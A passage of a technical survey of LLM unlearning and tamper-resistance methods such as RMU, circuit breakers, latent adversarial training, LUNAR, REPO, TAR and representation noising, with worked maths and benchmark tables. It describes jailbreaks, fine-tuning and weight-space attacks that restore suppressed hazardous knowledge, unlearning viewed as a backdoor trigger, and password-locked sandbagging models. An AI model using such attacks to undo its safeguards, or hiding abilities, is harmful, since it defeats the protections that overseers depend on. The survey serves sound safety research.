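The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' coordinates. The vector u is a random vector of length one. Li and colleagues draw its entries between 0 and 1 before training and keep it fixed for every token and every step. The number c sets the length of the target, c·u. The forget term is zero when every forget token has activation c·u, and the retain term is zero when activations on retain text have not changed.

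Take an activation with three coordinates, h = (2, 1, 0), and let u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c = 10. The target is cu = (6, 0, 8), and the squared distance to it is 16 + 1 + 64 = 81. The gradient with respect to h is twice the difference, (−8, 2, −16). A step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of that from h, which gives (2.8, 0.8, 1.6) and a squared distance of 51.84. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, so the steps shrink as h approaches the target and training converges, unlike with gradient ascent. In real training, the optimiser changes weights that all tokens share rather than moving h itself, so h takes a less direct route.

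The retain term gets a large weight, α, which is 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. If a retain activation shifts by 0.1 in one coordinate, that token's loss increases by 12.

The loss uses only the activations at layer ℓ, and the optimiser updates only the MLPs in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues set ℓ to 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and to 15 for Yi-34B. In Zephyr, 29 of the 32 layers therefore keep all their original weights. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, Li and colleagues alternate between updates on the two forget sets.

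Before RMU used a random target, a version called CUT steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues then found that random vectors of the same length worked equally well, and concluded that the effect came from making the activations longer.

### Why one scrambled layer ruins the logits

If every forget token reaches the later layers as nearly the same vector, those layers compute nearly the same scores whatever the text was. A longer vector strengthens this effect because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. If the added vector makes an activation ten times longer, the rest of the activation has about a tenth of its usual influence.

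Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, express the argument mathematically. They assume that each forget token's activation is c·u plus a small random error, and they approximate the later layers as linear around c·u. The logits then follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on c·u and whose spread depends on how much the later layers amplify the error. To test this, they gave Zephyr 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at each of the first 30 tokens of its answers. After RMU, these logits were lower and less spread out, a sign that the model was less confident.

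A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, the activation vectors became much longer just after layer 7, and the model produced gibberish. Cancelling the added vector, which the note calls "junk", restored about 71% of the lost biology accuracy and 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy, so a large part of RMU's effect is suppression.

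One hypothesis in the note is that the rest of the loss is deeper because some neurons' old contributions are gone. In the key-value picture of the MLP, RMU's code changes the values that neurons add and leaves the keys alone. A neuron that used to add something useful when it fired on virology may therefore still fire on it but add junk. Preliminary checks of this hypothesis were inconclusive.

### Fitting the target to the layer

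The best value of c varies widely between models. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for Yi and Mixtral. Dang and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer. They added noise to activations at one layer and measured the relative change in each later layer's output. Deeper layers were less sensitive, so they need a larger c for the same disruption. The forget loss also failed to converge when the activations were already longer than c, which made RMU less effective at middle and late layers. This is probably because a layer can only add to the residual stream. To reach a short target, it would have to cancel a long vector that differs from token to token, whereas it can get close to a long target by adding a vector much larger than the existing one.

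Their Adaptive RMU replaces c with β‖h₀‖, a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. With β = 5, the activation of length 2.24 in the example above gets a target of length 11.2, and an activation of length 40 gets a target of length 200. This scaling made unlearning effective at most layers with no extra computation.

### The original results

Li and colleagues reported these scores for RMU, before and after unlearning:

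| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

This was a large advance at the time. The best of three older methods tested on Zephyr lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it wrecked the model's ability to hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.43. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

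The overall drop in MMLU is small, but the losses are heavy in the subjects closest to the forget sets. Zephyr's score on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Its college biology score fell by only about five points. Li and colleagues attribute this imprecision to their retain set of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but training on those tended to restore the knowledge they wanted to remove.

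Two further tests seemed to show that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations, did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The second test was an automated search for a nonsense suffix that would make the model answer. The search took under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but on the unlearned version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

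Neither test reveals much about what is in the weights. Once RMU has overwritten the activations, the later layers no longer have the input they need to retrieve a fact, so a probe can't find the fact even if the weights still store it. The suffix search relies on gradients with respect to the prompt's tokens. Dang and colleagues point out that these gradients are close to zero when the activation is c·u regardless of the tokens, so they can't guide the search.

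Li and colleagues wrote that RMU might obscure knowledge more than unlearn it. They unlearned Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Its WMDP cybersecurity performance recovered. The published curve is for CUT, the first released version of the method, but they state the same conclusion for RMU. Because they retrained on the forget set itself, some of the recovery may be new learning. They recommended RMU for models that a company serves from its own computers, where it can unlearn again after customers train them. They wrote that malicious actors could trivially put the information back into downloadable models.

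Moving the activations far from their original values is therefore not enough to make forgetting last, because retraining has to repair only three layers. The other 29 can already work with the repaired activations.

### Forget-set words as a trigger

The forget loss applies to every token in a virology paper, including "the" and "of". The retain loss keeps the activations on those common words close to their original values in other texts, so training can satisfy both losses by pushing activations toward the random vector whenever distinctive vocabulary appears. Pal and colleagues' result with keywords is consistent with this explanation.

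*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears. In unlearning, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, its vocabulary as the trigger and c·u as the misbehaviour. If this is right, the unlearned model should fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set.

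They tested this by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. A question about, say, contract law keeps its right answer, and one of the wrong options becomes easier to rule out. Even so, the unlearned models did much worse than the original Zephyr. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that came back with the remedy described below:

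| Method | Accuracy lost, relative to the original model | Regained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0% | 34.2% |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| NPO with a squared-error retain term | 27.8% | 18.5% |
| SimNPO with a KL retain term | 44.4% | 32.3% |
| SimNPO with a squared-error retain term | 47.9% | 74.2% |

Accuracy fell more on average with the logit methods than with RMU, so the problem isn't limited to losses on activations. For RMU and its variants, accuracy fell further as c or β increased. This is a reason against unlearning at deep layers, which requires a large c.

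The remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain target from h₀ to h₀ + δ, where δ is a small random vector. For logit methods, it adds the noise to the original model's activations at one layer and uses the resulting logits as the retain target. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, including those caused by a stray trigger word. WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores stayed about the same. More noise helped up to a point and then began to reduce accuracy.

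Dang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They estimate the probability that a model trained with noise cancels the effect of a trigger word as

p ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the trigger word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r is the ratio of the loss's steepness with the trigger word to its steepness without it. If η = ν and r = 1, the probability is about 0.35, and no amount of noise can raise it above 0.5. The measured recoveries are better evidence than this bound, though the main test used only one trigger word. The noise also leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. According to the paper, it only blurs the boundary between text that sets off the junk and text that doesn't.

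### Aiming at selected coordinates

RMU pushes all the coordinates of an activation towards the random target, including those that ordinary biology needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, weight each coordinate by how strongly it responds to forget text compared with retain text. In their best version, the weight is

I = log(1 + v_f / v_r)

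where v_f and v_r are the coordinate's average activations on forget and retain text. They then divide all the weights by the largest one. The target for each coordinate is c times its weight times a random sign, +1 or −1. Suppose one coordinate averages 2 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and another averages 1 and 4. The raw weights are 1.10 and 0.22, which become 1 and 0.20. With c = 10 and signs of − and +, the targets are −10 and 2.

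Chen and colleagues compared this method, SRMU, with RMU and Adaptive RMU on Zephyr, using two retain sets. One was Wikipedia text. The other was harmless text on the same subjects, which shared 21% of its words with the forget set in biology and 28% in cybersecurity. WMDP is the average for the two subjects:

| Method | MMLU, Wikipedia | WMDP, Wikipedia | MMLU, same subjects | WMDP, same subjects |
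|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 28.4% | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0% | 26.0% | 51.2% | 43.5% |
| SRMU | 57.1% | 27.2% | 52.5% | 37.7% |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, the three methods perform similarly, though Adaptive RMU removes slightly more of the target knowledge and slightly more general ability. The harder condition is closer to what a developer wants. SRMU does clearly better there, but its WMDP score is still 13 points above guessing, and its MMLU score has dropped six points.

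It is less clear why SRMU works. On forget text, a coordinate with a weight near zero gets a target near zero, not its original value, so SRMU still changes the unimportant coordinates. This may do little harm, since the model forgot almost nothing when Chen and colleagues set the entire target to zero. Replacing the random signs with random values between 0 and 1 gave almost the same result (27.6% on WMDP and 56.7% on MMLU, against 27.2% and 57.1%), so the signs seem to matter little. But MMLU fell to 29% when every sign was +1, which is hard to reconcile with the good result for random values that were also all positive. Removing the weights lowered MMLU by about five points, which suggests that most of SRMU's benefit comes from them. Chen and colleagues measured only WMDP and MMLU, so their results don't show whether SRMU resists retraining any better than RMU.

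### Aiming at a concept

If the added vector disrupts the model through its length, its direction can be chosen for another purpose. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness. For truthfulness, they trained a linear classifier to tell the activations of true answers from those of false ones, then used the classifier's weights, scaled to length one, as the concept vector w.

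They tried two forget targets. The first, h₀ + c·w, adds the concept to the original activation. The second, h₀ − c·(h₀·w)w, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the concept. For h₀ = (2, 1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the first target with c = 10 is (8, 1, 8), and the second with c = 1 is (1.28, 1, −0.96).

On Zephyr, adding the truthfulness vector lowered the average WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2% and MMLU from 58.4% to 54.9%. It also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9% on questions with a single right answer. Using a random vector instead gave slightly better unlearning and barely changed truthfulness. Subtracting the truthfulness vector lowered the TruthfulQA score to 26.1%. The classifier was trained on TruthfulQA questions, so the gain may not extend to truthfulness in general.

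The sentiment results are more worrying. Dang and colleagues added a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment, then asked Zephyr to classify negative sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, compared with 77.1% after unlearning with a random vector. Film reviews are unrelated to virology or hacking, so the vector must be affecting text far from the forget set, despite a retain loss on Wikipedia articles. WMDP and MMLU scores showed little sign of this, at 26.5% and 54.8%, so someone could deliberately slant a model and present the change as a safety measure.

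An ordinary random vector is unlikely to have such an effect by accident. By Dang and colleagues' bound, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has less than a one in 300 million chance of having a cosine similarity above 0.1 in absolute value with a given concept vector. The bound assumes that all directions are equally likely, but RMU's original vectors have only positive entries, and two drawn independently have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. They should still be nearly orthogonal to any concept vector whose positive and negative entries roughly cancel, but not to one with a large imbalance between them.

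The vector also has to stay fixed during training. If it pointed in a new random direction at every step, the pushes would cancel out and the average target would be h₀.

### Knowledge, toxicity and other models

Steering towards a random vector works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that an RMU-like loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They argue that factual recall relies on a fairly localised mechanism, while toxicity is spread across a model's layers. They trained toxicity classifiers at several depths of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers, so no single direction would work for the whole model.

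Their forget loss for toxicity therefore acts on nine layers, three early, three middle and three late. It is the sum, over these layers, of the squared dot product between the last token's activation and that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the activation at each layer has no component along that layer's direction. Using this loss reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

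For hazardous knowledge, Atil and colleagues kept RMU's random target but replaced squared distance with one minus cosine similarity in both terms of the loss. The target's length, which c sets, then has no effect. This challenges Li and colleagues' view that longer activations cause the unlearning, although training may lengthen the activations even when the loss doesn't reward it. Atil and colleagues also let training adjust α, the weight on the retain loss, in whichever direction lowers the total loss. The weakness of this rule is that the retain loss can't be negative, so reducing α lowers the total even if the model is getting worse.

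They scored each method by multiplying forgetting by retained MMLU accuracy, with both corrected for guessing. A model that had 60% on MMLU and had forgotten everything in WMDP at no cost would score 0.47:

| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
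| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A score of zero here means that MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which happened to Mistral with Adaptive RMU and to Llama with the cosine version. RMU itself improved the score substantially only on Mistral. Better tuning might help, since the right layer and the right c differ so much between models. But most of the evidence for RMU and its variants comes from Zephyr, which is a fine-tuned Mistral, so the many good results there may be weaker evidence about other models than they seem.

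## Circuit breakers: turning activations away from their old direction

RMU works well only if the length of its target suits the model and the layer. Circuit breakers need no target because their loss only penalizes activations on harmful text for pointing in their original direction. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) developed this loss from RMU's and called it representation rerouting.

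### A loss on the angle

With h(t) for a token's new activation and h₀(t) for its original one, as in RMU, the loss is

L = a · mean over harmful tokens of ReLU(cos(h(t), h₀(t))) + b · mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

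Let h₀ = (1, 0) be the original activation. If training has turned it to h = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and so is the token's loss. At h = (0, 1), the vectors are perpendicular and the loss is 0. At h = (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.6, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0, so turning h past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Without ReLU, the loss would be lowest when h pointed opposite to h₀, and a retrainer could restore the old direction by flipping a sign.

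At (0.8, 0.6) the gradient of the cosine is (0.36, −0.48), which is perpendicular to h. A step of size 0.5 moves h to (0.62, 0.84). The cosine falls to 0.59, and h grows from length 1 to 1.04, because a perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer after training, even though the loss does not depend on length. This effect may be part of the reason.

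At step t of T training steps, the weights are a = α(1 − t/2T) and b = α · t/2T. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, α was 10 and T was 150, so a fell from 10 to 5 while b rose from 0 to 5. Starting with no weight on the retain term does little harm, since the activations have not yet moved. The loss acts on layers 10 and 20, and training changes only low-rank adapters in the layers up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

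RMU sends the activations of all forget tokens to the same point. Circuit breakers let each token's new activation take any direction at a right angle to the old one, which leaves 4,095 dimensions in a space of 4,096. When Zou and colleagues used RMU's fixed random target in their own set-up, training did not converge. Drawing a new random target at every step worked if all its entries were positive, though less well than the cosine loss, and failed if the entries were centred on zero. This is probably because centred targets cancel out over many steps, as they would in RMU, whereas targets with only positive entries share a large common component.

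The cosine loss can reach zero without removing any information from the activations. Suppose training paired up the coordinates of every harmful activation and changed each pair (x, y) to (−y, x). Each new activation would be at a right angle to the original, so the loss would be zero, but the original could be recovered exactly by reversing the change. The later layers would produce nonsense only because they hadn't been trained on activations in this form. Training is unlikely to find this exact solution.

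### Stopping an answer and removing knowledge

Zou and colleagues built the method to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attacker who gets past the opening, for example by writing the first words of the answer, often gets the rest. Circuit breakers act on the activations of the harmful answer, so they should interrupt it whichever prompt led to it. The training data were harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. For models that already refused well, such as Llama-3, Zou and colleagues found it practical to drop the requests and keep only the answers, so that the activations would be those of a model complying rather than refusing.

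Circuit breaking was a clear advance in 2024 as a defence against harmful prompts. Averaged over nine attacks and plain requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 9.8% of harmful requests, down from 76.7%, and Llama-3 with 3.8%, down from 38.1%. Their MT-Bench scores dropped by less than 0.1, but Llama-3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against these models with an attack that requires access to the weights and optimises the vectors fed into the first layer instead of searching for tokens.

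Low compliance with harmful requests is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to answer them. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to monitor the unmodified model's activations and halt the answer when it detected harmful content. On five of the tests, compliance averaged 14.3% for Mistral with this monitor and 11.2% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the monitor, which gave it an advantage, but it came close to the circuit breakers' score without removing anything from the weights.

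*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. After the experimenters added representation rerouting, several ways of bringing out the ability without the password, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19% of it. With the password, accuracy was within 0.04 of the original ceiling, so rerouting had made the ability much harder to reach but left it intact. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports the same distinction with a different technique. Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers left the knowledge behind them in place, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the answers.

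A longer search by fine-tuning may do better than the one that stalled at 19%. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared ways of suppressing hazardous biology knowledge and found that at least one attack overcame each method tested. Fine-tuning was especially effective.

### Latent adversarial training

If a small disturbance can bring back suppressed knowledge, training could include that disturbance. This is the idea of latent adversarial training (LAT), which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added to several existing methods. Each update has two parts:

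1. Inner search: with the weights fixed, find a vector δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the model predict the forget text as well as possible when added to its activations.
2. Outer step: with δ in place, change the weights to lower the unlearning loss.

Suppose the right answer's logit is the dot product of h with an unembedding row of length 3. A δ of length 0.5 along that row raises the logit by 1.5. If a rival answer's logit stays the same, training has to push the right answer's logit at least 1.5 below the rival's before the inner search fails. This protects only against disturbances shorter than ε, and retraining the weights can move the activations further than that.

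Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to RMU and to a version of gradient ascent whose loss levels off as the right token becomes unlikely. Both unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B, which started at 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity. For retraining they used just two examples from the forget set, repeated for 20 steps, and took the best score along the way:

| Method and subject | Before retraining | After retraining | Relearning gap |
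|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 points |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 points |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 points |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 points |

Two documents can't teach a model much biology, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have already been in the weights. Across all the tests, retraining closed 74.7% of the distance to the original score without LAT and 59.9% with it. These percentages make LAT look more resistant to retraining than the table does, because the relearning gap was no smaller with LAT in either pair. The models with LAT ended lower because they started lower, and the same 6.6 points were a smaller share of their distance to the original score. A lower final score is still useful, and LAT lowered RMU's MMLU score by only 1.2 points.

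### LUNAR: redirecting towards "I don't know"

RMU and circuit breakers both tend to produce gibberish on forgotten topics. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, wanted a model that would say plainly that it could not answer. They collected reference prompts to which the model already responds this way, such as questions about imaginary countries or requests it refuses as harmful. They then computed

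r = (mean activation on reference prompts) − (mean activation on forget prompts)

The target is h₀ + r for forget text and h₀ for retain text, where h₀ is the output of the MLP at one layer. The basic version trains only that MLP's W_out. Because W_out acts linearly, the best weights can be found exactly by least squares, though gradient training usually takes less compute. Dang and colleagues mention ReVa, a 2026 variant of RMU that likewise replaces the random target with a refusal vector.

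Suppose activations average (2, 1) on the forget prompts and (0, 3) on the reference prompts, so r = (−2, 2). Forget activations of (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) get targets of (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3). Both targets are near the reference average, but they still differ by (1, 0), as the original activations did. The targets therefore preserve whatever distinguished one forgotten fact from another.

Shen and colleagues tested unlearning methods on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts. They scored each method by how far it fell short of two ideals, no word overlap with the forgotten answers and complete overlap with the retained ones, so lower scores are better. With Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and NPO 39.8, while a model trained without the forgotten contracts scored 34.1. LUNAR could beat that model because refusals score better than invented answers. A model that doesn't know a contract's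 date invents one, which may share words with the right answer.

LUNAR also resisted attackers with access to the weights in its developers' own tests, including an attack that subtracted r again, but by 2026 further tests had shown that the knowledge could still be recovered. LUNAR also had a weak effect on hazardous knowledge in the comparison in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), lowering Zephyr's WMDP biology score only from 64.7% to 55.3%. RMU lowered the score to 45.2% in the same comparison, but Li and colleagues had reported 31.2% for RMU, so the tuning may explain part of LUNAR's weak result.

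Another experiment by Kim and colleagues helps explain why redirection at one layer is fragile. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's questions about invented authors and another on all but 5% of them. The second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, though many of those tokens are ordinary words. When they replaced one of its activations with the first copy's, it predicted every token correctly. The later layers can output a fact they were never trained on, so retraining only needs to restore the activation that carries it.

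Their own method, TULIP, also uses a cosine, but between the activation and the correct token's row of unembedding weights. TULIP squares the cosine, so the loss penalizes pointing away from the answer as much as pointing towards it. For each answer, it applies the loss at the layer where that answer becomes the model's top choice and remains so through all later layers. TULIP lowered the biology score to 37.0%, and MMLU fell from 58.9% to 52.8%.

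### Making two kinds of text indistinguishable

Representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO) comes closer to demanding that information disappear. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used it to remove toxic language, not knowledge. Their data consist of prompts that each have a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small network, the discriminator, looks at each token's activation in the last layer and estimates whether it came from a toxic text. The language model trains to make it fail:

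L = α · (KL divergence from the original model on harmless text) − (1 − α) · (the discriminator's cross-entropy)

The discriminator's cross-entropy on a toxic token is 0.11 if it assigns a 90% probability to the token being toxic, and 0.69 if it can only guess, at 50%. The discriminator also keeps training, so hiding toxicity from an outdated version of it isn't enough. The "preference" in the method's name refers to the paired data. The loss that acts on the logits is the KL term, and the method uses no term from NPO or direct preference optimization (DPO).

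Sepahvand and colleagues then retrained the models for three passes over ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, for prompts from a separate dataset, before and after this retraining:

| Method | GPT-2 Medium (originally 0.513) | Gemma-2B (originally 0.486) |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
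| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity before and after retraining on toxic examples. Circuit breakers did worst on GPT-2, where toxicity ended well above its original level, so some of the rise must be new learning from those examples. On Gemma, circuit breakers had removed little toxicity to begin with, so their tiny relearning gap is as uninformative as NPO's was on scientific abstracts. Retraining REPO's models on harmless text raised toxicity by only 0.001.

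Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO changed the weights more than NPO and DPO did, and they cite earlier work that links larger changes to better resistance to retraining. But ten examples is very little retraining, and REPO can erase only what its discriminator can detect. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity after REPO was 0.24 with a one-layer discriminator, compared with 0.19 with the usual two layers. Applying REPO to hazardous knowledge would also require a harmless counterpart for each dangerous passage, which is much harder to write for a laboratory protocol than for an insult.

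## Training against a simulated retrainer: TAR and representation noising

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances to its activations, but a retrainer changes its weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), simulates retraining during unlearning. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

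TAR first applies a more conventional unlearning method called random mapping. Like RMU, it pushes the activations of forget text towards random vectors, but it acts at every layer, gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector, and measures the angle to the target instead of the distance. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, random mapping alone lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but retraining raised it to 61.6% on average. The second stage addresses this weakness.

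### One update of TAR

Each update in the second stage has five steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on text that an attacker might use.
2. At intervals along the way, for example after every fourth step, measure a tamper-resistance loss on the copy's predictions for a separate batch of forget text.
3. Compute the gradient of each of these losses with respect to the copy's weights at that point, and average the gradients.
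4. Compute the gradient of a retain loss on the original model.
5. Discard the copy, and move the original's weights against a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The objective is

L(θ) = λ_TR · mean over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the copy's weights after fine-tuning.

The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, could be the attacker's cross-entropy with its sign reversed, but this can diverge, as gradient ascent can. Tamirisa and colleagues tried it with a cap on the loss and found that the original model learned to make the copy's loss jump only in the first few steps of the attack. The loss was low again at later steps, so an attacker would only have to keep training.

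They used negative entropy instead. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13 for "Paris", "Lyon" and "London" have an entropy of 0.82, and the maximum for three tokens is log 3, or 1.10. For Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens the maximum is 11.8. At that point the cross-entropy is also 11.8 whichever token comes next, so the attacker's loss can't fall while the entropy stays at its maximum. With this loss, the entropy eventually reached its maximum at every step of the simulated attacks.

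The retain loss has one term on the logits and one on the activations:

L_retain = cross-entropy on retain text + ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h₀ is the activation in the model as random mapping left it.

### A shortcut and its cost

Step 5 applies a gradient computed at the copy's weights to the original's weights. An exact calculation would also account for how changing the original alters the path of the whole attack, which would require differentiating through 64 steps of fine-tuning on a model with billions of weights. The shortcut treats the attack as a fixed shift, as if moving the original by some amount moved the attacked copy by the same amount.

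This can be far from true. Suppose the attacker's loss is shaped like a bowl and each step closes a tenth of the distance to the bottom. After 64 steps, only 0.9⁶⁴ of the starting distance remains, or about 0.1%. Moving the original by 1 would move the attacked copy by only about 0.001, but under the shortcut it is treated as moving by 1. The gradient gives the direction in which the attacked copy should move, but moving the original that way may not bring the copy there. Real loss surfaces are not bowls, though, and the rise in entropy during training shows that the shortcut can work.

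Even with the shortcut, TAR takes a lot of compute. Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 updates, which required 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs for a model of 8 billion parameters. By comparison, training circuit breakers took 150 steps on one GPU. TAR also saves compute by treating each point along a 64-step attack as the end of a shorter attack. Running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 steps per update instead of 64.

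Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer ones gave longer protection. With 64 simulated steps, a test attacker made no progress for several hundred steps of real retraining.

### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) also tries to make retraining harder, but without simulating it. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) treat retraining as a path from the released weights to a harmful model. They argue that this path becomes less likely as the activations Z carry less information about the harmful text X that produced them.

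The measure of this is mutual information, I(X; Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If X is equally likely to be any of four texts and Z shows which one it is, the mutual information is 2 bits. If Z is the same random noise for all four, it is zero. Later layers work only from Z, so the output Y can't contain more information about the text than Z does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

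Gradient ascent can make the output uninformative while leaving plenty of information in earlier layers, the same weakness that Xu and colleagues found in reversible forgetting. Rosati and colleagues therefore act on the activations as well:

L = (cross-entropy on harmless text) + α · (noise term) − β · (cross-entropy on harmful text)

In theory, the noise term is the KL divergence between the distribution of activations for a given harmful text and a standard Gaussian. If it were zero for every harmful text, the activations would have the same distribution for all of them and would contain no information about which text the model was reading.

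In practice, representation noising replaces the KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, computed layer by layer. Given a sample of harmful activations and a sample of Gaussian noise, this statistic compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. The discrepancy is zero when the two distributions match.

The practical version guarantees less than the theory, because it can make activations look like noise without removing the information in them. Suppose each activation were a single number, and the activations for harmful texts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A smooth, reversible function could turn that spread into a bell curve by sending 0.16 to −1, 0.50 to 0 and 0.84 to 1. As a group, the activations would then look exactly like Gaussian noise, but reversing the function would still show which text was which. The circuit-breaker loss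 has a similar weakness, since a reversible rotation can bring it to zero.

Rosati and colleagues tested the method on harmful answers and toxic text, not on WMDP. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers and used a classifier to score the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Without a defence, the score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With representation noising, it rose only to 0.12 or 0.13. When they removed the noise term from the loss, the score rose to between 0.70 and 0.77, so the resistance in these tests came from that term.

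### The same attacks, run again

The first version of the TAR paper reported 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and representation noising on the models that each method's developers had released.

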